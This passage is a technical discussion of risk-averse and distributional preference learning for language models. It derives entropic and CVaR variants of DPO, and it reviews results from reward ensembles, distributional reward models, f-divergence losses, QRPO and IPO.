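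A realistic dataset does not show how much the minority loses. Under the Bradley–Terry model, someone who values B 11 points below A would choose B about once in 60,000 times, so a loss of 11 looks the same as a loss of 100. Shirali and colleagues estimate the variance of the reward difference from pairs of answers by the same person, but their formula relies on an approximation for small differences. With Bradley–Terry choices, it gives a variance of 1.4 for B against A, even with the correct mean difference, while the true variance is 15.2.

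One could measure a large loss in smaller steps by asking the same person for a chain of comparisons that runs from A to B through responses with intermediate rewards. With enough answers, one could fit a separate reward function for each person.

#### A common zero

Even a reward function that fits each person's comparisons perfectly would not determine the certainty equivalent, because comparisons fix each person's rewards only up to an additive constant. Adding 10 to both of the minority's rewards makes A worth 11 to them and B worth 0. This changes none of their choices, and the difference between the means is still 0.7. But the certainty equivalents become 1.11 for A and 1.93 for B, so the optimal probability of B rises from 0.0002 to 0.70.

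This is because entropic risk gives more weight to people with lower rewards, and the constants determine who those people are. Shirali and colleagues prove more generally that, under weak conditions, preference data can determine the ordering given by an aggregate of people's rewards only if the aggregate is a weighted sum plus a constant. They mention that this excludes maximizing the reward of the worst-off group. It also excludes entropic risk across people.

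To use a certainty equivalent, a developer therefore has to decide what counts as equally good for everyone. The developer could assume that some baseline response, such as a polite refusal, has the same reward for each person. Aouad and colleagues make this kind of assumption by setting the utility of an "outside option" to zero for every user. In the example, treating A as equally good for everyone again gives B a value of −7.70. Choosing what to treat as equally good is a judgment about how to compare people, and collecting more preference comparisons cannot settle it.

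### Learning a distribution of rewards

Siththaranjan and colleagues try to recover some of the missing spread with distributional preference learning. The model predicts a distribution of scores for each response instead of a single score. The variation represents "hidden context", meaning anything that affects people's choices but is not an input to the model, such as the annotator's identity or the instructions they received.

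In one version, each response has a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The model treats the two rewards in a comparison as independent draws, so the probability that response a beats response b is

Φ( (μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²) ),

where Φ is the normal distribution function. Training chooses the means and standard deviations that best explain the choices. A single pair cannot separate the two. A choice rate of 90% fits a mean difference of 1.28 with a combined standard deviation of 1, and it fits 12.8 with 10 equally well. Any information about the spread comes from patterns across many pairs, together with the assumptions of normality and independence.

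The overall scale remains undetermined even then, because multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same positive number changes no choice probability. But it can change which response has the higher certainty equivalent. At λ = 1, a response with mean 2 and standard deviation 1 is worth 1.5, more than a sure reward of 1. If all rewards are tripled, the response is still worth 1.5, but the sure reward is now 3, so the ranking reverses. Ranking responses by a low quantile, such as the 1% quantile Siththaranjan and colleagues use, avoids this problem because quantiles scale with the rewards.

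They tested the method on a dataset in which annotators judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness, with no label showing which criterion was used. They then used the reward models to score pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, one safe and one harmful. The table shows how often each model scored the harmful response higher, and how often its scores matched annotators' judgments of helpfulness on ordinary prompts.

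| Reward model | Harmful response preferred | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, combined data | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal distribution, ranked by mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal distribution, 1% quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical distribution, ranked by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
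| Categorical distribution, 1% quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The categorical version assigns probabilities to a fixed set of evenly spaced scores. With the 1% quantile, it had roughly half the error rate of the standard model trained on the same data, but its accuracy was two points lower. Without the quantile, both distributional models did worse than the standard one. The mixture of objectives was also detectable in the normal version, where the responses explained 53% of the variation in reward on the combined data, compared with 89% and 77% on the separate halves.

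These 2023 results concern the ranking of prepared responses and do not show how a policy trained on the scores would behave. The two objectives also conflict sharply on jailbreak prompts, which makes the spread unusually easy to detect.

*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) fits an uncertainty scale within DPO but does not assume that the scale measures annotation noise, because disagreement can also come from unclear tasks or real differences in preference. It also finds that variation in response length can affect the fitted scale even when the strength of preference stays the same.

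### Ensembles and pessimistic rewards

When the uncertainty comes from the reward model, developers can train several models and compare their scores, usually to prevent overoptimization, in which a policy finds responses that a reward model mistakenly scores highly. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) compared three ways to combine the scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The mean offers little protection if one model greatly overestimates a response, but the lowest score prevents this error as long as at least one model doesn't make it.

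Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) show in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* that all three are versions of the certainty equivalent. They set λ = 1/β, so the certainty equivalent approaches the mean as β grows and the lowest score as β approaches zero. For a normal distribution, it equals μ − σ²/(2β), so β determines the weight on the variance and the weight doesn't need to be tuned separately.

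Tying λ to β is convenient, but, as they acknowledge, β measures trust in the reference policy while λ measures distrust of the rewards. With the two tied, halving β doubles the effect of the mean reward on the log-odds of a response and quadruples the effect of the variance. A developer who lowered β to let the model move further from the reference would therefore also make it much more averse to uncertainty.

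The variance formula can give a value that is too high or too low when a response's possible rewards are lopsided. For B, it gives −5.9 at λ = 1, which is too high. At λ = 2 it gives −13.5, while the correct value is −8.8 and the worst possible reward is −10. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance formula for small ensembles, because the exact formula is hard to estimate from a few scores. If one draws five rewards for B, the chance of missing the bad outcome is 59%, and both formulas then give 3.

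The reward models in an ensemble also need a common zero. Training on comparisons determines a model's scores only up to an added constant for each prompt, so part of the spread between models may be meaningless until one aligns their scores. Models trained on the same data may also all make the same mistake, in which case their agreement is weak evidence that the score is right.

Other methods estimate the uncertainty differently. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) draws N responses, subtracts a multiple of an uncertainty estimate from each response's score, and picks the response with the highest result. The estimate is meant to be large for responses unlike the reward model's training data. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) builds calibrated uncertainty into the reward model and uses it during GRPO training. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025)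 compared an ordinary policy with one that accounts for the variance of the reward estimates. When those estimates were highly variable, the variance of the ordinary policy's return was 16 times that of the other policy, but the difference was smaller when they were not.

Uncertainty about a response's average reward should shrink as the reward model gets better data, but disagreement between people may not. A penalty on the combined spread from both may therefore persist long after the average reward is well known.

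### Methods that use information about annotators

Shirali and colleagues tested how much DPO gains from knowing which users disagree. They relabeled a dataset of chatbot conversations with three simulated types of user, who preferred long, short and medium-length text, and fine-tuned Llama-3-8B. With anonymous labels, the ranking that DPO learned agreed with the average reward of the three types on 67.4% of test pairs. This rose to 71.7% when they used labels on which all three types agreed and adjusted the loss accordingly. The experiment does not address risk aversion, because its target is the mean, but it shows that anonymous labels make DPO less accurate even on this easier problem.

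In *DARC*, Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) apply the certainty equivalent directly to people's ratings. Without changing the language model, their method generates several candidate responses, collects ratings for each from several people, and picks the candidate with the highest certainty equivalent. Ratings measure how much someone dislikes a response, and they have a common zero if people use the scale in the same way. A second version considers only the candidates whose certainty equivalents are close to the highest, and picks the one that raters disagree about least.

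The table gives ratings from a separate group of people on MT-Bench, a set of test conversations. The tail score is the average over the worst 10% of prompts.

| Selection rule | All prompts, mean / tail | Most disputed fifth, mean / tail |
|---|---|---|
| Highest mean | 7.56 / 6.73 | 7.62 / 6.10 |
| Rule from *From Curiosity to Caution* | 7.82 / 7.15 | 7.81 / 6.94 |
| Certainty equivalent | 7.84 / 7.36 | 8.18 / 7.43 |
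| Certainty equivalent, then least disagreement | 8.08 / 7.62 | 8.34 / 7.60 |

The tail improved greatly, especially on disputed prompts. The mean rating also rose, by up to 0.72 points, which risk aversion alone cannot explain. If the estimates were exact, no rule could achieve a higher mean than picking the candidate with the highest estimate. The mean probably rose because a candidate with a few enthusiastic ratings often looks better than it is, and penalizing disagreement corrects for this. Zou and colleagues similarly show that a disputed response needs more ratings to establish its average. Part of the benefit may therefore come from better estimates of the mean, and that part would shrink with more raters.

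They also report a combined score, the mean minus twice the average disagreement. On the disputed prompts, the table's scores for both certainty-equivalent rules are 0.30 too high, judging by the means and disagreement levels beside them. The corrected scores, 6.70 and 7.04, are still well above the highest-mean rule's 5.62.

Collecting several ratings for every candidate is expensive, so they also tried substituting the spread of a reward model's scores when the same response is reworded. Its rank correlation with human disagreement was 0.65, or 0.41 after controlling for the average score and length. That is good enough to flag prompts on which people are likely to disagree. It is much weaker evidence of how badly a response would affect the people who dislike it, which dominates the certainty equivalent.

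## Whether a DPO-style loss survives

DPO works because the probability that one response beats another depends only on two log-ratios of the policy. A DPO-style loss survives under a risk-sensitive objective if the optimal policy's implied reward, h = β log(π*/π_ref), also gives the choice probabilities, with no unknown constant left over. This depends mainly on whether annotators respond to the risk-adjusted score or to the original reward.

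### When the loss stays the same

With the KL penalty inside the risk measure and a fixed reward for each response, the Gibbs policy is optimal and ordinary DPO applies.

If the reward of a response is uncertain and the objective averages certainty equivalents, the optimal policy has h(y) = CE(y) + constant. If annotators choose y₁ over y₂ with probability σ(CE(y₁) − CE(y₂)), the constant cancels and DPO learns this policy. The loss, the data and the trained model are the same as before, and only the meaning of h has changed. A developer therefore can't make a model more cautious by adopting this interpretation. The caution has to come from the annotators, who might, for example, mark down an investment tip because it could go badly wrong.

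The algebra also works if the Bradley–Terry model holds for the marginal reward g*, but that assumption is harder to believe because g* depends on the policy. In the running example with entropic risk at λ = 2, annotators would have to choose at the 90% and 57% rates calculated earlier, and these rates would have to change whenever a developer changed β, which annotators presumably don't know.

### When annotators respond to the original reward

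Now suppose that the Bradley–Terry model holds for r, that the objective measures risk over sampled responses, and that the KL penalty is outside. For an optimized certainty equivalent, the optimal policy has

h(y) = u(r(y) − b*) + k,

where k is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. If u is strictly increasing, we can invert it:

r(y₁) − r(y₂) = u⁻¹(h(y₁) − k) − u⁻¹(h(y₂) − k).

The benchmark b* cancels, but k is now inside a nonlinear function. It would cancel for every pair only if u were a straight line, which is the case of expected reward. (Mean–variance can fail even earlier, because its utility function is not always increasing.)

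However, the policy determines k. For a smooth u, the benchmark satisfies E[u′(r(Y) − b*)] = 1, and substituting the inverse gives

E_π[ u′(u⁻¹(h(Y) − k)) ] = 1.

This equation contains only h and k, so the choice probabilities are still a function of the policy. However, they depend on its whole distribution over responses, not just on two log-ratios.

Constants also remain when a method combines several implied rewards nonlinearly. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) scores each response by the lowest reward that an ensemble of policies implies. Each policy has its own constant for each prompt, and these constants affect which policy gives the minimum, so the formula for the combined policy must include all of them.

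### The entropic DPO loss

For entropic risk, u(t) = (1 − exp(−λt))/λ, and therefore u′ = 1 − λu. The condition on k reduces to E_π[h(Y) − k] = 0. Since the average of h under the policy is β times the KL divergence, k = β KL(π‖π_ref). Now define

κ = 1/λ + β KL(π‖π_ref).

(This κ is unrelated to the aversion to variance in the mean–variance case.) The optimal policy then satisfies

κ − h(y) = (1/λ) exp(−λ(r(y) − c*)).

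Taking logarithms and subtracting removes c*:

r(y₁) − r(y₂) = (1/λ) log[ (κ − h(y₂)) / (κ − h(y₁)) ].

Putting this difference into the Bradley–Terry model gives the entropic version of the DPO loss:

L(π) = −E[ log σ( (1/λ) log[ (κ − h(y_l)) / (κ − h(y_w)) ] ) ].

As λ goes to 0, κ grows like 1/λ. Writing m for β KL(π‖π_ref), the margin inside σ is

(1/λ) [ log(1 + λ(m − h(y_l))) − log(1 + λ(m − h(y_w))) ],

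which tends to h(y_w) − h(y_l), the margin in ordinary DPO.

In the running example with β = 2 and λ = 2, the KL divergence of the optimal policy is 0.108, so κ = 0.5 + 0.216 = 0.716.

| Response | Policy | h | κ − h | Recovered gap from the response above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 0.133 | −1.836 | 2.552 | |
| Middling | 0.401 | 0.370 | 0.345 | 1.00 |
| Good | 0.466 | 0.669 | 0.047 | 1.00 |

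Each value of κ − h is exp(2) times the next one, so the formula recovers the true reward gaps.

The risk-seeking version replaces λ with −γ. h must then stay above β KL(π‖π_ref) − 1/γ, so each response has a minimum probability. For γ = 2 in the running example, the policy must give every response at least 0.80 times its probability under the reference, however bad the response is.

#### The cap on log-ratios

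For the risk-averse loss to be defined, h must stay below κ for every response in the data. Equivalently, the implied reward of a response must be less than 1/λ above the policy's average implied reward, so

π(y)/π_ref(y) < exp( KL(π‖π_ref) + 1/(λβ) ).

In the running example, no response can be more than 1.43 times as likely as under the reference policy, and the good response is already 1.40 times as likely. The cap is much higher when λβ is small. With λ = 1 and β = 0.1, it is at least 22,000 times.

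If a dataset contains each pair only once, minimizing the loss pushes h(y_w) toward the cap κ, because the predicted probability of the annotator's choice approaches 1 and the loss on that pair approaches zero as h(y_w) approaches κ. If λ is above 1, the gradient with respect to h(y_w) also grows without limit. A step that takes h(y_w) past κ leaves the loss undefined, because it then contains the logarithm of a negative number. An implementation would need small steps or some form of clipping.

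#### Estimating κ

Ordinary DPO needs only the probabilities of the two responses in each pair. The entropic loss also needs the KL divergence at each prompt, which is an average over all responses the policy could generate.

The comparisons don't determine κ, so it can't be learned from them along with the policy. In the running example, κ = 0.5 with the policy (0.194, 0.384, 0.422) fits the choice probabilities exactly as well as κ = 0.716 with the policy in the table. For every positive κ, some policy fits perfectly. Only the formula for κ, with its KL term, identifies the policies that match the chosen β.

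Errors in κ matter most for good responses, because κ − h is smallest there. In the running example, if κ is 0.05 too high, the recovered gap between the good and middling responses is 0.70 instead of 1, and if it is 0.05 too low, the loss is undefined. An error of 0.05 in κ corresponds to an error of 0.025 in the KL divergence. Averaging about 270 sampled log-ratios would reduce the standard error to that level, though long responses would probably need many more. Zhang and colleagues' risk-aware DPO applies nested risk measures token by token. It avoids sampling complete responses because its extra term depends only on next-token distributions along the responses in the data.

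*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) already includes the KL divergence in a preference loss. It trains on single responses labeled desirable or undesirable, and measures each response's implied reward from a reference point equal to KL(π‖π_ref). The paper motivates this reference point with prospect theory, a psychological account of how people judge gains and losses. According to *SLIME* (2026), implementations estimate the reference point from mismatched outputs within a training batch. That saves sampling, but a response written for one prompt is not a sample of what the policy would write for another. This shortcut would be riskier with the entropic loss, because a small error in κ can make the loss undefined.

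#### A perfect fit may not be the optimum

If a policy reproduces all the choice probabilities, then κ − h(y) must equal C exp(−λr(y)) for some constant C. Averaging both sides under the policy and using the definition of κ gives C = exp(λc)/λ, where c is the policy's certainty equivalent. With this C, the equation is the first-order condition from the entropic case. The loss therefore reaches its minimum at every policy that satisfies the condition, including local maxima and minima of the original objective.

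In the earlier example with two responses, λ = 10 and β = 1, three policies fit the preferences perfectly: a local maximum of the objective that gives the bad response 44% of the time, a local minimum that gives it 2.8% of the time, and the global maximum, which practically never gives it. When the probability of the bad response is between 2.8% and 44%, the good response is above the cap and the loss is undefined. Training that starts at the reference policy and takes small steps will therefore end at 44%, with a perfect fit to the data. The risk-seeking version avoids this problem because its objective has only one stationary point.

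### Why CVaR preferences cannot be recovered

For lower-tail CVaR with the penalty outside, the implied reward is

h(y) = min(r(y), t*)/α + constant.

If both responses are below the threshold t*, then r(y₁) − r(y₂) = α(h(y₁) − h(y₂)), and the DPO loss works with αβ in place of β. But all responses above the threshold have the same h, so a loss based on h must predict a 50% choice rate for any two of them, whatever their rewards are.

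Estimating a constant cannot fix this, because the policy no longer contains the information needed to recover the rewards. In the running example with α = 0.1 and β = 2, the optimal policy gives the middling and good responses equal probability. This policy stays the same for any reward of the good response from 1 to about 2.39, even though the rate at which annotators prefer the good response to the middling one rises from 50% to 80% over that range.

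Fitting the data anyway produces a policy far from the CVaR optimum. The true choice rate between the good and middling responses is 73%, so maximum likelihood makes the good response more likely than the middling one. Applying the DPO loss with weight αβ = 0.2 to all pairs produces a policy that gives the good response 99.3% of the time, compared with 49.8% at the CVaR optimum.

*Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) describes the same ties in reinforcement learning. In one of its examples, an agent that maximizes CVaR values two different plans at exactly 2.5 and has no signal for choosing between them. One remedy is to include some of the mean in the objective, with the utility function

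u(s) = ws + (1 − w) min(s, 0)/α,

where w is between 0 and 1. This function is strictly increasing, so the inversion works, and k is the α-quantile of h under the policy. Above the threshold, r(y₁) − r(y₂) = (h(y₁) − h(y₂))/w. A small w stays close to pure CVaR but magnifies errors. At w = 0.05, an error of 0.1 in the difference in h becomes an error of 2 in the reward gap. The quantile also has to be estimated for each prompt, like the KL divergence in the entropic loss.

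### Changing the divergence instead

A developer who keeps expected reward and changes the penalty faces a much easier problem. Let the penalty be β times the f-divergence E_ref[f(π/π_ref)], which is the φ-divergence from the section on duality with f in place of φ. If the optimal policy gives every response some probability, the first-order condition becomes

r(y) = β f′(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + constant.

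A new penalty changes only the function applied to the policy's probability ratio, which we can compute directly. The constant stays outside that function, so it cancels as in DPO. A new risk functional changes the function applied to the reward, and solving for the reward means inverting that function, which puts the constant inside the inverse.

In *Beyond Reverse KL*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) derived this result and replaced the logarithm in the DPO loss with f′. They tested several divergences on a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained on conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. The table gives the accuracy and the entropy of the outputs; higher entropy means more varied text. Reverse KL is the usual penalty.

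| Divergence | f′(t) | Accuracy | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | log t + 1 | 67.2% | 12.25 |
| Jensen–Shannon | log(2t/(1 + t)) | 66.8% | 12.31 |
| α-divergence with parameter 0.5 | 2(1 − t^(−1/2)) | 61.7% | 12.90 |
| Forward KL | −1/t | 54.3% | 13.01 |

The Jensen–Shannon penalty gave about the same accuracy as the usual penalty, with slightly more varied outputs. Forward KL increased variety further, but its accuracy was close to chance.

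*Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization* (Omura, Fujita and Kataoka, 2025) makes a different change to the penalty, splitting the KL divergence into an entropy term and a cross-entropy term and multiplying the entropy term by a factor a. The constant still cancels, and the loss changes only in the coefficient of log π, which goes from β to aβ. With a = 0.9, the score on grade-school mathematics problems rose from 26.4 to 28.8, though the standard deviations over three runs were about 2 points. With a = 0.95, the score on a coding test rose from 28.8 to 30.7, with standard deviations below 0.5.

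Entropic risk also fits the f-divergence formula if we hold κ fixed. It corresponds to

β f′(t) = −(1/λ) log(κ − β log t).

In a DPO-style loss, risk aversion therefore acts like a change of divergence that differs between prompts and shifts during training. This suggests an algorithm that alternates between fitting the policy with κ fixed and recomputing κ. In the running example, κ rises from 0.5 under the reference policy to 0.598 after one round and then approaches 0.716. The algorithm still requires an estimate of the KL divergence.

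#### Responses with zero probability

The f-divergence formula fails if the optimal policy gives a response zero probability, because lowering that response's reward further can't lower its probability. With the penalty f(t) = (t − 1)²/2 and β = 0.5, the optimal policy in the running example is (0, 0.167, 0.833). The formula gives a reward gap of 0.25 between the bad and middling responses, but the true gap is 1. The bad response's reward could be −100 without changing the policy. This penalty therefore loses reward differences among the worst responses, rather than among the best as CVaR does.

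Wang and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring that f′ be invertible and undefined at zero. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) give a more exact condition in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*. If f is smooth and f′(t) has a limit as t goes to 0, a DPO-style loss exists if and only if that limit is minus infinity, whether or not f is convex. When the limit is minus infinity, giving a little probability to a response that had none always reduces the penalty by more than it could reduce the reward.

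*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) keeps the squared penalty and adds the KL divergence, which prevents zero probabilities. Its method, χPO, replaces log t in the DPO loss with t + log t. If rewards span a range R, the optimal policy can make a response at most 1 + R/β times as likely as the reference does, up to a constant factor, whereas the KL penalty alone allows exp(R/β). With R = 1 and β = 0.1, these are 11 and about 22,000. The entropic cap also limits large increases in probability, but it comes from diminishing utility and rises with the policy's KL divergence. χPO also clips the margin in its loss, and the entropic loss could use a similar safeguard.

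#### A nonconvex example

Pipano and colleagues propose SquaredPO, which uses f(t) = (log t)²/2, so f′(t) = (log t)/t. They want to prevent displacement, in which DPO lowers the probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected response. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarize Reddit posts and had GPT-4 compare the trained model's summaries with the original model's.

| Training epochs | SquaredPO win rate | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
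|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8% | 51.2% | 51.8% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 48.9% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 51.0% | 48.3% | 34.7% |

DPO deteriorated badly with more training, while SquaredPO did not. But SquaredPO hardly improved on the original model, so the result is better evidence that it is stable than that it learns well.

The choice of β = 0.01 may explain much of the difference. To represent a reward gap of 1, DPO needs a difference of 100 between the two log-ratios. SquaredPO can represent the same gap by keeping the chosen response's probability unchanged and reducing the rejected response's probability to 3.4% of its original value, which is a far smaller change.

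Pipano and colleagues give another explanation, that a loss resists displacement only if f has its minimum at 1 or above. I don't think the location of the minimum can be a property of the loss, because adding a multiple of t − 1 to f moves the minimum without changing the divergence or the loss. For instance, the KL divergence comes from both t log t, which has its minimum at 0.37, and t log t − t + 1, which has its minimum at 1. In SquaredPO, f′ rises until t = 2.72 and then falls, so two different probability ratios can give the same reward. As with the entropic loss, a policy that fits the preferences perfectly may then not be the best one.

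### Fitting a reward first

One can also give up the direct method and fit a reward model to the comparisons. The unknown constant in its scores doesn't matter, because b* shifts by the same amount. The search over one number described earlier then finds b* for each prompt, which makes u(r − b*) an ordinary reward that any standard method can train on.

That includes DPO itself. Once b* is known, the developer can relabel each pair with the probability

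σ( u(r(y₁) − b*) − u(r(y₂) − b*) )

and use these probabilities as soft labels in the ordinary DPO loss. In the running example with λ = 2, the labels for neighboring responses change from 73% and 73% to 90% and 57%, and DPO then converges to the entropic policy (0.133, 0.401, 0.466). The same procedure works for CVaR, where any two responses above the threshold get a label of 50%. A search over the whole range of rewards also avoids the local maxima that the entropic loss cannot detect.

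This approach requires a reward model and a set of reference samples for each prompt, which are much of what DPO was meant to avoid. The reward model also has to be accurate about very bad responses, although preference comparisons can hardly distinguish a very low reward from a far lower one. The entropic DPO loss has the same weakness.

### Regression with a known normalizer

If numerical rewards are available, a model can learn from single responses instead of pairs. The Gibbs formula gives h(y) = r(y) − β log Z, so a model could learn h by regression if the normalizer Z were known. Estimating Z from samples is hard because rare high rewards dominate the average of exp(r/β). Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, calculate that the estimate would take about 10^40 samples for normally distributed rewards with standard deviation 1 and β = 0.1. An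 earlier method, DRO, trains a second network alongside the policy to predict the normalizer.

Matrenok and colleagues avoid the estimate by changing the reward. They replace r(y) with its quantile q(y), the share of the reference model's responses that score no higher. If rewards are continuous, q is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 under the reference policy for every prompt, so

Z = ∫₀¹ exp(t/β) dt = β(exp(1/β) − 1).

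The model then learns h(y) = q(y) − β log Z by minimizing the squared error.

They compared this method, QRPO, with DPO and two other methods that use pairs. REBEL fits differences in reward, and SimPO adjusts for response length. They trained 225 models per method and selected the best using validation data. The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The chat scores are length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 after training on two datasets. The coding score is the average share of tests passed on LeetCode problems.

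| Method | Chat, Magpie-Air | Chat, UltraFeedback | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 47.7% | 39.4% | 30.2% |
| REBEL | 46.3% | 39.5% | 26.1% |
| SimPO | 49.2% | 47.0% | 22.3% |
| QRPO | 50.6% | 49.8% | 32.7% |

With Mistral 7B, QRPO's advantage almost disappeared. QRPO scored 44.4% on the first chat dataset, compared with 44.0% for SimPO, and tied with DPO and SimPO at 38.8% on the second.

The coding result is encouraging but doesn't quite match the theory, which treats the share of tests passed as continuous. Suppose the reference model fully solves a problem on half its attempts. These solutions all have q = 1, and at β = 0.1 the regression target for each is ten times its reference probability, which would give them an impossible total probability of 5. Matrenok and colleagues derive a separate normalizer for rewards with few possible values, which would avoid this.

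#### Adding risk aversion to the regression

Their method also allows any transformation of q, because the normalizer is still a one-dimensional integral. We can use this to add risk aversion. Since q has the same distribution for every prompt, the benchmark b* is also the same for every prompt and needs to be computed only once. For CVaR of q with α = 0.1 and β = 0.1, the threshold is 0.91, the normalizer is 0.1, and the regression target is

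h(y) = 0.230 − 10 max(0.91 − q(y), 0).

The optimal policy draws 90% of its responses from the best 9% of the reference model's responses, without favoring any of them over the others. Since the rewards are known, it doesn't matter that responses above the threshold share one value of h.

But quantiles don't capture how bad the worst responses are. If the worst response appears once in 10,000 samples, its quantile is 0.0001 whether its reward is slightly below the others or 100 points below. This method can make a model avoid low-ranked responses, but it can't make the model avoid a disastrous response more strongly than a mildly disappointing one with the same quantile.

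It would also need more reference samples per prompt than the one or three that were enough for Matrenok and colleagues in chat. With a single sample, the estimated quantile is 1 if the response scores at least as high as the sample and 0 otherwise. The average of any transformed target is then linear in the true quantile, so the curvature that expresses risk aversion disappears.

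## Ψ-preference objectives and transformed rewards

Annotators supply choices rather than rewards, so one can also write the objective in terms of choice probabilities and express the attitude to risk through a function of those probabilities. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) proposed a family of such objectives in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. DPO corresponds to one member, and another reproduces the double exponential of entropic risk without its local maxima.

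### The objective and its solution

Let p(y ≻ y′) be the probability that an annotator prefers response y to response y′. Choose a nondecreasing function Ψ and a comparison policy μ, usually the policy that wrote the responses in the dataset. The Ψ-preference objective is

E[Ψ(p(Y ≻ Y′))] − β KL(π‖π_ref), with Y drawn from π and Y′ from μ.

Average over Y′ first:

g(y) = E_μ[Ψ(p(y ≻ Y′))].

The choice probabilities and μ do not depend on π, so g(y) is a fixed number for each response. The problem is therefore the ordinary KL-penalized one with g as the reward, and its solution is the Gibbs policy for g. This does not require the Bradley–Terry model and holds even if annotators tend to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

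If the Bradley–Terry model does hold, then Ψ acts as a utility function for the difference between two rewards. With u(t) = Ψ(σ(t)),

g(y) = E_μ[u(r(y) − r(Y′))].

The shape of u determines the attitude to risk, as in an optimized certainty equivalent, but here the benchmarks come from the comparison responses. The table shows four choices of Ψ for the running example, with β = 2 and the uniform reference policy as μ. The last column gives the implied gap between the bad response and a hypothetical one with reward −10.

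| Ψ(q) | u(t) | Bad, middling, good | Implied gaps between neighbors | Gap from −10 to bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| log(q/(1 − q)) | t | 0.186, 0.307, 0.506 | 1.00, 1.00 | 10 |
| q | σ(t) | 0.300, 0.332, 0.368 | 0.20, 0.20 | 0.30 |
| log q | log σ(t) | 0.250, 0.338, 0.412 | 0.60, 0.40 | 9.6 |
| 1 − (1 − q)/q | 1 − exp(−t) | 0.109, 0.351, 0.540 | 2.34, 0.86 | about 82,000 |

The log-odds in the first row turn a choice probability back into a reward difference, so g(y) equals r(y) minus the average reward under μ. That average is the same for every response, so the solution is the Gibbs policy that DPO learns.

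### Identity preference optimization

Setting Ψ(q) = q gives identity preference optimization (IPO). *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) describes it as ordinary KL-penalized training in which a response's reward is the probability that it is preferred to one from the reference policy.

Azar and colleagues wanted a bounded Ψ because log-odds grow without limit as preferences approach certainty. If annotators always prefer one of two responses, the log-odds are infinite and DPO gives the other response zero probability, however large β is. If the reference policy and the comparison distribution each give the two responses equal probability, IPO gives the preferred response probability σ(1/(2β)), which is 56% at β = 2 and 99% at β = 0.1. In small datasets, annotators can agree unanimously by chance. If 80% of people prefer a response, three randomly chosen annotators will all prefer it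 51% of the time. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) likewise uses IPO because DPO's implicit reward is unbounded and can outweigh the KL term.

IPO also has a simple loss. In terms of the implied reward h, it is

L(π) = E[ (h(y_w) − h(y_l) − 1/2)² ],

up to a constant factor. Each comparison enters the derivation twice, once as the winner against the loser with outcome 1, and once as the loser against the winner with outcome 0. The difference in h that best fits both outcomes is 1/2.

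This loss does not obviously lead to the right policy, because the pairs have inconsistent targets. In the running example, the choice rates of 73%, 73% and 88% give average target gaps of 0.23 between bad and middling, 0.23 between middling and good, and 0.38 between bad and good. No h can match all three. The least-squares fit has gaps of 0.204, 0.204 and 0.408, which are exactly the differences between the responses' probabilities of beating a draw from μ. This result depends on drawing both responses in each pair independently from μ. A dataset that contains some pairs more often than this would give a different fit.

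The regression also depends on Ψ being linear. Each choice is recorded as 1 or 0, and the average over many choices is the choice probability. If Ψ is curved, averaging Ψ over the choices does not give Ψ of that probability.

#### What the experiments showed

Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on toy problems with three or four actions and no language model. In one problem, the dataset contained three pairs, each appearing once, and their preferences formed a consistent ranking. DPO converged to always choosing the top action for every β they tried, while IPO stayed closer to the uniform reference as β increased.

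In another test, the fourth action beat each of the others 75% of the time, and the first action beat the second 99% of the time but lost to the third and fourth 75% of the time. They report that at β = 0.1 IPO chose the fourth action, while DPO chose the first because of its 99% win rate against the second. If all pairs were equally common, the exact DPO solution would also rank the fourth action first. At the minimum of the DPO loss, each action's fitted average win rate matches its observed one, and a higher fitted reward always means a higher fitted win rate. The fourth action wins 69% of the time on average (counting a comparison with itself as a half), and the first wins 50%. With a common μ and enough data, DPO and IPO always rank actions in the same order but differ in how far they move the policy.

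The bound that protects IPO from noisy preferences also makes it a poor choice for avoiding disasters. In the running example, the response with reward −10 has an implied reward only 0.30 below that of the bad response. At β = 2, IPO makes the −10 response 14% less likely than the bad response, relative to the reference policy, and lowering its reward to −1,000 would barely change that figure. σ(t) is concave for positive t but convex for negative t, so IPO is risk-seeking about responses that usually lose.

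### An exponential Ψ and its link to entropic risk

To get risk aversion, take

Ψ(q) = (1 − ((1 − q)/q)^λ) / λ.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, (1 − q)/q equals exp(−(r(y) − r(y′))), so Ψ is exponential utility applied to the reward difference. Averaging over the comparison response gives

g(y) = (1 − exp(−λ r(y)) E_μ[exp(λ r(Y′))]) / λ = (1 − exp(−λ(r(y) − b_μ))) / λ,

where

b_μ = (1/λ) log E_μ[exp(λ r(Y′))].

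This is the transformed reward from entropic risk, except that b_μ replaces c*, the certainty equivalent of the trained policy. As λ goes to 0, Ψ becomes the log-odds and the objective reduces to DPO.

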